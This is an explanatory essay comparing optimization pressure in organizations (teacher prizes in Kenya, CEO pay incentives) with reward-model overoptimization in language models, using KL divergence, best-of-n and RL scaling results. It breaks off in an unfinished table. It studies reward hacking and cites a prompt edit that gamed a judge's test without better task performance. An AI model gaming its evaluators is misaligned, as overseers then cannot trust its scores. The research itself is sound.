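# Can Optimization Pressure in Organizations and in Trained Models Be Measured on One Scale?

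## What is optimization pressure, and what would a common scale for it have to do?

Optimization pressure is how strongly a reward, a selection rule or a training procedure pushes a score up. The term is common in machine learning, but it describes an older situation, in which an overseer rewards a number because the thing that matters is hard to measure. A school system does this when it pays teachers for exam results, and a company does it when it trains a language model on scores from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In both cases the score can rise while what it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse, and writers on both expect this problem to grow as the pressure increases. But it is far from obvious that "more pressure" means the same thing in the two cases.

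In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from a group of 100. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compares these schools with the other 50. The prizes (a suit, a tea set, bed linen) were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary and went to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam were given a lower score than guessing would earn, 15 out of 100 in most subjects. By the second year, scores on the reward formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools, but the effect was close to zero on a separate exam that didn't count toward the prizes. About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam. Headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions, while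 teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that pupils learned nothing extra.

The language model comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is trained to predict human preferences, and its output serves as the score. Because human judgments are expensive, the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and later fell.

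The reward formula in Kenya and the small reward models at OpenAI were each a *target measure*, or proxy, meaning a score that earns the reward and stands in for something harder to measure. The *true goal* is what the target measure is meant to track, such as pupils' learning or people's actual preferences. Experiments need a substitute for the true goal too, so Glewwe and colleagues used the unrewarded exam and Gao and colleagues used the large "gold" reward model. *Gaming* means raising the target measure in ways that do not serve the true goal, for instance by coaching pupils to guess on multiple-choice questions. *Overoptimization* is a narrower term for the range in which the target measure still rises while the true goal falls. The Kenyan results look like gaming without overoptimization, since scores on the unrewarded exam stayed roughly flat, whereas the gold score in the OpenAI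 experiments fell.

### Goodhart's law and the missing quantity

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Its familiar form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original version already used the word "pressure": a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell's law, a related law from the social sciences, is explicitly about degree, since it holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more prone the indicator is to corruption.

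Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization breaking the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. They add that the importance of such effects "depends on the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy". This is plausible, and most later work takes it for granted, but it assumes that optimization power is a quantity that a prize scheme or a training run can have more or less of.

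Their formal model does supply one, for a special case. An overseer accepts only those states of the world in which the target measure reaches some threshold, and a higher threshold means more pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection pressure takes other forms, and they give no rule for converting between them. More recent papers use other quantities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a budget of KL divergence, a measure (explained below) of how far a model has moved from its starting point. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the share of candidates that survive a cut on the proxy, so keeping the top 1 percent is stronger pressure than keeping the top 10. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents pressure as a parameter λ, and lowering it amounts to tightening the constraints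 on an agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says overoptimization happens "when optimization pressure increases too much", which also treats pressure as an amount. These could all be measures of the same quantity, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are of temperature, or of different quantities that share a name.

The mechanisms give some reason to suspect the second. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds. In the *regressional* kind, selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise. In the *extremal* kind, selection reaches a region where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* kind, the overseer's intervention breaks that relation, and in the *adversarial* kind, another agent with different aims breaks it. Teachers who respond to a prize fit the adversarial kind best, since it includes incentives that backfire. Gao and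 colleagues attribute the falling gold score in their experiments mainly to the extremal kind, and thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind. They also work out a simple regressional case, in which the score is the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case the true goal keeps rising with the score, but more slowly, and no amount of pressure produces overoptimization. The effect of pressure therefore depends on what is wrong with the target measure as well as on how hard someone pushes.

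### What the studies vary

Studies of people vary the size of the bonus, the time people have spent under the target, and the stakes, meaning whatever else depends on the score, such as a job or a school's survival. Stakes have no natural unit, so researchers often have to rate them by judgment. Studies of models instead use the number n in best-of-n sampling, the number of training steps, and KL divergence.

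Best-of-n is the simplest of the methods for models. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. With n = 1 there is no pressure. The model itself does not change, however large n gets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model in this method as "a reranker rather than as a training objective".

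Reinforcement learning does change the model. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each round of adjustment is called a training step, and a run may have thousands. Each step starts from the model produced by the previous one, so the changes can add up to a large difference from the original model.

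KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) puts a number on how far. Let q(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability after optimization. Then

K = Σ p(y) · ln[ p(y) / q(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words: for each answer, ask how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the new model actually gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. K is zero only if nothing has changed.

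Two outcomes are enough to show how it behaves. In one of their proofs Aouad and colleagues consider a rule that must choose between a better and a worse response. The baseline tosses a fair coin. The new rule picks the better response with probability (1 + θ)/2, and its divergence from the coin toss is

K = ((1 + θ)/2) · ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) · ln(1 − θ).

If the rule picks the better response 75 percent of the time (θ = 0.5), K is 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits. At 90 percent, K is 0.37 nats. If the rule always picks the better response, K is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. The direction of the comparison also matters. Going from the 90 percent rule back to a fair coin gives 0.51 nats, not 0.37.

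The same example covers best-of-n. If we draw two responses from the fair coin and keep the better one, the result is good unless both draws were bad, so it is good 75 percent of the time, which again gives 0.13 nats. For language models, researchers normally use the formula K = ln n − (n − 1)/n instead of calculating K directly. It gives 0.19 nats for n = 2 and about 3.6 for n = 100. The formula is exact when no two draws ever tie, but ties are frequent with only two outcomes, so it overshoots here. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore treats it as an upper bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the review, adds that K can still be measured under best-of-n even though the model itself doesn't change.

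Developers also use KL divergence as a brake. If training maximizes the learned reward alone, the model may exploit the reward model's errors, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training objective usually includes a *KL penalty*:

maximize (average reward) − c · K.

The coefficient c, which most texts write as β, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat by which the model diverges from a reference model, often the one it started from. A high c keeps the model close to the reference.

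### Setting, displacement and measured gain

A scale of pressure could measure any of three stages in this process. The *pressure setting* is what an overseer or experimenter chooses, such as a bonus, a value of n or a penalty coefficient. The *displacement* is how far behaviour has moved from the *baseline distribution*, the spread of behaviour before anyone applied pressure. The *measured gain* is the resulting rise in the target measure, usually given in baseline standard deviations, like the 0.22 in Kenya.

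The six quantities from the two literatures do not all belong to the same stage.

| Quantity | When its value is known | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Before anyone responds | Setting |
| Stakes | Before anyone responds, often only as a rating | Setting |
| Time under a target | As the scheme runs | Setting |
| n in best-of-n | Before sampling | Setting |
| Training steps | As the run proceeds | Setting |
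| KL divergence | After comparing the new behaviour with the old | Displacement |

Plotting a bonus against a KL divergence is therefore a bit like plotting the dose of one drug against the blood level of another. The same setting can produce different displacements, just as the same dose can produce different blood levels in different people. Suppose that in the coin example the better response scores 1, the worse one scores 0, and c = 1. The ideal policy under the penalty then picks the better response 73 percent of the time and moves 0.11 nats. If the better response scores 2 instead and c stays the same, the policy picks it 88 percent of the time and moves 0.33 nats. In Kenya the prizes were the same in both years, but the gain on the formula rose from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations. Glewwe and colleagues think teachers took the scheme more seriously once they had seen it pay out.

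With best-of-n, an experimenter can know K roughly in advance, because a formula gives the maximum displacement for each setting. An experimenter can also impose a ceiling on K before training begins, which is how Aouad and colleagues use it when they write that K "constrains *optimization pressure*". How far the model moves under that ceiling is still a result of training. Nothing comparable exists for the teachers. Glewwe and colleagues recorded parts of their displacement, such as a rise of seven percentage points in exam-taking, but no one has a full distribution of what teachers do all day.

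Measured gain has its own weakness because honest improvement also raises it. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models that reason about law, includes a statistic, *regret gap*, intended to separate honest improvement from gains in the measure alone. It is the rise in the target measure minus a rescaled rise in the true reward. The rescaling comes from the first tenth of training, when the two are assumed to still move together. A gap of zero means they have continued to do so. But calculating the gap requires a measurement of the true goal, which overseers outside an experiment usually lack.

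### The test

A common scale should be a *sufficient index*: a number that fixes the effect on the true goal, whichever pressure setting produced it. More formally, let s be any setting, I(s) its value on the proposed scale, and ΔG the change in the true goal. The index is sufficient if a single function f gives

ΔG = f(I(s))

for bonuses, sample counts, training steps and the rest. If a prize scheme and a best-of-100 run had the same index, they would have to shift the true goal by the same amount, in baseline standard deviations. Nobody may calculate I from the true goal itself, since a scale built that way would pass automatically and predict nothing.

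Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimization will start to do harm, because the true goal cannot be expressed mathematically. A sufficient index would not remove that difficulty, but once someone had found that point by experience under one kind of pressure, they could use the index to locate it under the others.

The test is easy to pass with two outcomes, because behaviour can only move towards the higher-scoring one, so K determines the new probabilities and everything that depends on them. With three outcomes, it no longer does. Wahi imagines three outputs that are equally likely at baseline and equally worthless, one of which the target measure wrongly scores as 1. A policy that shifts probability away from the overrated output, to 70, 15 and 15 percent, has moved 0.28 nats and earns an average score of 0.15. Another policy moves only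 0.013 nats but raises the overrated output to 40 percent and earns 0.40. Since every output is worthless, the second policy's score overstates its true worth by far more, although it moved about a twentieth as far. The example is a little unfair to KL divergence as an index of *pressure*, since optimizing for a high score would not produce the first policy. But it does show that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved and not in which direction, and different methods of optimization may well move in different directions.

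A second example from Wahi shows a limit on what we can fairly expect of an index. It has five outputs with fixed true rewards and two target measures, one that overrates rare, poor outputs and one that overrates a common, worthless output. Under the first measure, best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. Under the second, the true reward falls from the start. The outputs, the baseline and the values of n are the same in both cases, so no function of n alone could fit both. The function f must not depend on the kind of pressure, but it must be allowed to vary with the target measure, the true goal and the baseline. The test is therefore reasonable within one experiment but very hard across the two literatures, because the teachers and the language models differ in all three.

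The type of scale determines which comparisons between its numbers have meaning. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gave the classification of scales that most scientists still use, and Narens (1981) states it in terms of which transformations preserve the information in a scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any transformation that keeps the order (a monotone transformation) is allowed. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, so the only allowed transformations are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. On a ratio scale, zero also has a fixed meaning, so only the multiplication is allowed. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses the standard example of temperature. The number in 90 degrees Fahrenheit is twice the number in 45, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 32.2 and 7.2, so the ratio has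 no meaning on these interval scales.

KL divergence and cash bonuses are both measured on ratio scales. Zero nats means the model has not moved, zero shillings means no bonus, and converting nats to bits or shillings to dollars only requires multiplying by a constant. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, which is why Gao and colleagues shift them so that the starting model averages 0. But two quantities can each have a ratio scale without sharing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts that, for Euclid, two magnitudes have a common measure when both are whole multiples of some other magnitude. No one has proposed an obvious candidate for that third magnitude in the case of shillings and nats.

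A sufficient index would get around this, but the test by itself establishes only an ordinal scale. If I is sufficient, so is its logarithm or its square, because f can absorb the change. An ordinal scale would be enough to say that a prize scheme applied more pressure than a best-of-100 run, and to carry a breaking point over from one to the other, but not to say that the scheme applied twice as much pressure or that the true goal declines more steeply under one than under the other.

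## Do KL divergence, sample count and training steps measure the same thing?

Before comparing models with teachers, we should check whether the quantities researchers use for models agree with each other. This should be easier, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning can use the same starting model, target measure and gold reward model, and researchers can calculate or estimate K for both. If K is a sufficient index, a best-of-n policy and a trained policy with the same K should have the same gold score.

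### From sample count to KL divergence

The best-of-n formula, K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, follows from a short argument about ranks. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original model's answers that score below it. An answer with u = 0.9 beats 90 percent of them. If answers never tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives its density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the scores affect the choice only through the ranks, comparing the two rank densities gives the same K as comparing the two distributions of answers:

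K = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du

= ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

= ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that the average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n.

| n | Average rank of the winner | K in nats | K in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.00 | 14.43 |

The formula does not depend on the prompt or the accuracy of the reward model. As long as it holds, K is a monotone function of n, so replacing n with K changes only the spacing of the scale. That change is large, because beyond the first few draws, each additional 2.3 nats requires about ten times as many samples.

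K can be calculated similarly for selection by a cut-off, which Maier, Maier and David use as their measure of pressure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that if a policy keeps drawing until an answer falls in a chosen subset, its K is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top 1 percent therefore gives a K of 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 has a slightly lower K of 3.6 nats, and the answer it selects falls outside the top 1 percent about 37 percent of the time.

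The best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on K, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had treated it as exact for several years. The paper's counterexample is again the fair coin. By n = 10 the policy almost always returns the better response and has a true K of 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. K can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the value for always returning the better response, but the formula keeps rising with n and gives 10 nats at n = 60,000.

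The size of the error depends on how often the model repeats itself. If no single answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates K by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats at n = 1,000 requires a δ of at most about one in 200 million. Most answers of a paragraph or more should easily be that improbable, but a multiple-choice letter or a yes-or-no answer cannot be. As n increases beyond the point where the top-scoring answer appears many times among the draws, the error grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the original model's probability of giving the winning answer.

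This makes n a slightly worse index than the table suggests. The same n can produce different displacements on different prompts, and the formula does not show the difference.

### The OpenAI experiments

The best-known test of K against a true goal is still the one by Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models trained on its labels had 3 million to 3 billion. In most runs the policy, meaning the language model under optimization, had 1.2 billion parameters. They optimized it with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. They trained without a KL penalty in all but one set of runs.

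Gold scores on a single prompt change erratically as the number of samples grows, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter reward model preferred "A sponge" out of 10 answers, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it preferred a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it preferred a pothole, which scored 0.55. A short answer like "A sponge" may also come up repeatedly in that many draws, and the formula for K starts to overshoot when answers repeat.

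Gao and colleagues described those averages with two equations. Writing d for √K and R for the change in the gold score, they fitted

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. In both equations α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it fades. The best-of-n equation is the same as α√K − βK, so the gold score rises with the square root of K and a loss proportional to K eventually overtakes it. The peak comes at d = α/(2β). In the equation for reinforcement learning the loss grows more slowly than K, and the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1).

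The researchers chose these equations because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The second equation can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n equation, which they settled on after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and for reinforcement learning a single α worked for every size.

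Two further results support K as an index within one method. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same K, though the larger model had moved less after the same number of training steps. The peaks would have been further apart if plotted against training steps. The sufficient-index test doesn't require the peaks to match, since it allows the curve to differ between baselines. Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty coefficient. Runs with a high penalty stopped moving earlier, but all the runs fell on one curve of gold score against K. K was therefore enough to predict the gold score without knowing the penalty, as a sufficient index should be. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

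Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also more before the gold score began to fall. Both methods had the same starting model, target measure and true goal, so these can't explain the difference. No single function converts KL divergence into the gold score for both methods. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

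Their reason is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score, so, as OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal". Suppose a model chooses between a better and a worse answer and, separately, between two greetings that don't affect the score. Both choices start at 50–50. Raising the better answer to 75 percent raises K by 0.13 nats. If training also pushes one greeting to 90 percent, K rises by another 0.37 nats, to 0.50, but the score doesn't improve any further. Best-of-n avoids most of this drift because it only ranks answers by score, whereas a training step changes weights that affect many things at once.

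Later work suggests that K alone may not predict gold reward, even within reinforcement learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests *reference resets*, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty holds the policy near its recent position instead of its original one. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, all the runs lasted 1,500 steps, but those with more steps between resets had a better trade-off between K and gold reward. Gradually lowering the penalty without moving the reference model also helped, but less. If gold reward at the same K varies with the training schedule, the single curve that Gao and colleagues found may depend on keeping most of the training procedure fixed.

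Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these *direct alignment* methods, adjusts the policy on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes relatively more likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's summary was better than a human one. The share of wins generally rose with K and then fell, so a similar hump appears even without an explicit score for the policy to exploit.

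The equation that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n equation, had a similar error. Their data therefore don't show which of the two shapes direct alignment follows. The constraint setting only loosely determines displacement. At the same setting, the smallest model moved much further than the larger ones, and models trained with IPO generally moved less than those trained with DPO. IPO models also showed less overoptimization, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one showed little or none.

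### From training steps to KL divergence

Training steps have no counterpart to the best-of-n formula, but in the OpenAI experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence increased roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Some calculus explains why a square is plausible. K is zero when the policy hasn't moved, and it can never be negative, so zero is its minimum and its slope there is also zero. For small changes, the first term that matters is therefore the squared one. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper reinforcement learning, derives this for an update of scale a:

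K ≈ ½ · a² · (curvature),

where the curvature depends on the direction of the update. Halving the update cuts K to a quarter. If successive training steps push the model the same way by similar amounts, the total change is proportional to the number of steps, and K to its square. If they pointed in unrelated directions they would partly cancel out, and K would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The near-quadratic growth in the OpenAI runs suggests that the steps mostly agreed with one another. That doesn't make their shared direction an efficient one, since many consistent steps can still carry the greeting along with the answer.

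The same approximation explains why these papers plot scores against √K. For small changes in the policy, the average score changes in proportion to the size of the change and K in proportion to its square, so the score should rise in a straight line against √K. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports roughly this pattern and infers that the change in the policy stayed small for most of the training.

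K therefore grows with the logarithm of the sample count but with roughly the square of the number of training steps. Suppose a training run has reached 2.5 nats, the same as best-of-32. If the quadratic rule continues to hold, doubling the number of steps takes the run to 10 nats, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to match it. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before performance on the true goal began to decline.

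The quadratic rule gives the shape of K's growth but not its size, which depends heavily on other settings. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on looped language models, which run the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics problems, K rose from 0.013 to 0.084 between the first and last 20 steps. A run on harder problems reached only 0.003. In four more runs with a very low learning rate, which scales each update, K stayed near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. By step count, the longest of these runs applied more than four times as much pressure as the shortest, but none meaningfully changed the model.

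Algorithms such as PPO also restrict K at each step. They clip the update, so that once an answer's probability has moved by more than a fraction ε, further change earns no more reward. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that for small updates this keeps the K of a single step to the order of ε², even without an explicit KL penalty. But the limit applies to the distance from the previous policy, not the original one, so the number of steps and the limit on each don't determine the total. For example, 100 steps of 0.0001 nats each give a total of about 1 nat if they all point the same way and about 0.01 if their directions are unrelated.

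Prompt edits are even harder to convert. Wahi includes them as a third way of optimizing a model system, alongside training and selection, and points out that limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit K. A one-line instruction can change behaviour much more than a long addition. In one production system, a prompt edit that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on the judge's test of the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model became no more precise at its task of finding defects.

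A training-step count is therefore a less direct measure than KL divergence, because it doesn't determine how far the model has moved from its starting point. Even when that divergence is known, the effect on the true goal can vary.

### Does the gap come from how reinforcement learning searches?

In theory, reinforcement learning does not need more KL divergence than selection to reach the same average score, so such a need is unlikely to explain the OpenAI result. Under a KL penalty with coefficient c, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/c) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is called *tilting*. No policy with the same K has a higher average score, so an ideal reinforcement learner would do at least as well as best-of-n. If baseline scores are normally distributed, best-of-1,000 raises the average score by 3.24 standard deviations,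 and the tilted policy with the same K raises it by 3.44.

The two ideals are also close in theory. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the best-of-n distribution approaches the ideal KL-constrained one as outputs get longer, if n is chosen to match the KL budget. The proof assumes that tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, are independent of one another, which is clearly false of language. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the result holds in the more realistic case where tokens come from a Markov chain, in which each token depends on those just before it.

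A family of methods called *soft best-of-n* connects best-of-n to the tilted policy. The system draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to win. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), this becomes ordinary best-of-n if the preference for high scores becomes absolute, and approaches the tilted policy if the preference stays moderate while n grows.

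If the ideal versions nearly coincide, the large gap that Gao and colleagues found must come from how an actual algorithm searches for a good policy. A later experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, supports this. It trained models to write text with positive sentiment, a task where the true reward was known. DPO and PPO have the same objective, but DPO earned more reward at every K compared, even when PPO used the true reward directly. Errors in the target measure can't explain that last result, because PPO was no longer using an imperfect measure, so the remaining explanation is how each algorithm turned movement into reward.

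However, the KL-penalty runs by Gao and colleagues don't fully fit this explanation. If reinforcement learning needs more K only because it wastes movement, a penalty on K should reduce the waste and raise both the target measure and the gold score at any given K. The penalty did raise the target measure, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score, so the extra points all came from gaming. A more efficient search might therefore close the gap between the methods on the target measure but leave much of the gap on the true goal.

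If training produced exactly the same distribution of answers as best-of-n, the two would have the same K and the same gold score, regardless of the training algorithm. *BOND* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n with only one draw per prompt. To the extent that this succeeds, the gap between training and best-of-n disappears.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that K can predict an outcome across training methods, though the outcome was a different one, *forgetting*, which is the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task, but when they plotted forgetting against K, the two methods fell on one curve. A quadratic in K explained 96 percent of the variation in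 forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in language models. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and both models showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old skills.

Their K averages over the original model's answers, which is the reverse of the K in the OpenAI experiments, so the numbers are not comparable. Distance alone plausibly predicts forgetting fairly well, because almost any large movement can damage old skills. But whether a movement helps or harms the true goal depends much more on its direction. In the greeting example, the extra 0.37 nats might well cause some forgetting, but they do not improve the score.

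The most recent large experiment also seems at first to compare selection and reinforcement learning on equal terms. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They used two optimization methods, best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and tilting. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that each method reached at any level of pressure.

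With M for the number of comparisons, the peak gain followed

peak gain ≈ a + b·√(ln M)

under both methods. For the smallest proxy the equation explained 99.2 percent of the variation with best-of-n and 99.1 percent with tilting. For the largest, the figures were 97.2 and 97.0. The fit remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The choice of the square root is less certain than these figures suggest, because for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels.

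This is good evidence that the amount of preference data limits both methods in a similar way, but much weaker evidence that K means the same thing for both. The horizontal axis is M, which describes the target measure, and comparing only the peaks leaves out pressure. Two methods could reach the same peak at very different values of K and still fit this law. K does appear in the theory behind the experiment, which predicts that the possible gain grows with √K until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, more pressure brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

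The tilting in this experiment also involved no training. Aouad and colleagues took the 8,192 answers that the original model had already written and gave the higher-scoring ones more weight. This approximates the policy an ideal reinforcement learner would reach, but it leaves out the search through the model's weights, which is the part most likely to have caused the gap. We would expect best-of-n and tilting to give similar results, as they did, if the search is responsible, but we would expect much the same if something else in reinforcement learning also contributed. A direct test would train policies by reinforcement learning against the same proxies and plot their gold scores against K, next to the best-of-n curve. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

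## Do bonus size, stakes and time under a target measure the same thing?

Researchers who study organizations cannot calculate a KL divergence, so they have to describe pressure by its settings, such as bonus size, stakes and time under a target. These are different things, but it would help if each had an agreed measure. Bonus size looks like the best candidate for one because money already has a unit.

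### Three measures of a chief executive's incentives

The chief executive officer (CEO) of a large American company usually owns shares in it, along with options to buy more. When the company's value changes, most of the effect on the CEO's wealth comes through these holdings and not through salary or bonus. The target measure is therefore the company's market value, and economists have measured the strength of the incentive in three ways:

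- *Dollars per dollar*: the rise in the CEO's wealth when the company's value rises by one dollar. For someone who holds only shares, this is the fraction of the company they own.
- *Dollars per percent*: the rise in wealth when the company's value rises by 1 percent. It depends on the dollar value of the CEO's stake.
- *Percent per percent*: the same rise in wealth, expressed as a percentage of the CEO's annual pay.

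*A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*, by Edmans, Gabaix and Landier, reports medians for the 500 largest American companies in 1999: a company value of $19 billion, CEO pay of $6.2 million a year, and a percent-per-percent incentive of about 9. A CEO with all three median values would gain about $560,000, or 9 percent of a year's pay, from a 1 percent rise in the company's value. But that rise is worth $190 million, so the same CEO would gain only $2.95 for each extra $1,000 of value.

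Numbers like the $2.95 caused alarm when they first appeared. In 1990 the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated that CEOs of large listed American companies gained only $3.25 for each $1,000 they added to the company's value, and concluded that companies were paying them like bureaucrats. Several studies found that this dollars-per-dollar measure falls steeply as companies get larger. If it is the right measure of incentives, CEOs have the weakest incentives at the largest companies, where the most value can be lost.

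Edmans, Gabaix and Landier dispute this. They start from how large a stake a CEO needs before it stops being worthwhile to shirk, which in their model includes pursuing pet projects as well as not working hard. Suppose shirking costs the company a fraction e of its value, whatever its size. Suppose also that the private benefit to the CEO is worth k · e · w, where w is annual pay and k is a constant. A CEO with a stake of value V then loses e · V by shirking and gains k · e · w, so the smallest stake that prevents it is V = k · w. If S is the company's value, the three measures under this contract are

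percent per percent: V/w = k

dollars per percent: V/100 = k · w/100

dollars per dollar: V/S = k · w/S.

Only the percent-per-percent measure is the same in every company. The other two depend on how pay changes with company size, and earlier research had found that pay rises roughly with the cube root of size. Dollars per percent should therefore have a size elasticity of 1/3, meaning it is a third of a percent higher in a company that is 1 percent larger. Dollars per dollar should have an elasticity of 1/3 − 1, or −2/3.

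Suppose two companies have equally good CEO contracts, but one company is eight times as large as the other. The larger company's CEO earns twice as much and has a stake worth twice as much, but owns only a quarter as large a fraction of the company. The larger company's incentive is therefore twice as strong when measured by the value of the stake, a quarter as strong when measured by the fraction owned, and equally strong when measured by the ratio of stake to pay.

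Edmans and colleagues checked these predictions on the CEOs of the 500 largest companies in each year from 1992 to 2006. They estimated elasticities with respect to company value of −0.61 for dollars per dollar, 0.39 for dollars per percent and −0.005 for percent per percent, none statistically distinguishable from its predicted value. The fit is good, but the first two estimates are one finding, because dividing a stake by the company's value always lowers its elasticity by exactly 1. The third would also be near zero if boards followed a rule of thumb, such as keeping the CEO's stake at a fixed multiple of annual pay, even if that multiple was too small to prevent shirking.

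The fit is also looser outside the largest companies. In their survey of the field, *Executive Compensation*, Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) use about 1,500 companies of all sizes from 1992 to 2014 and find elasticities of about −0.35 and 0.55. They attribute the difference partly to the smaller companies and partly to measuring ownership as a share of the company's equity instead of its total value, which includes debt. If pay still rises with the cube root of size in this wider sample, the percent-per-percent measure rises with company size instead of staying flat, with an elasticity of about 0.2.

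The survey's figures for the median CEO in 2014 show how much the choice of measure matters. Standard & Poor's, the company that compiles these stock indices, groups companies by size:

| Companies | Share of company owned | Dollar value of stake |
|---|---|---|
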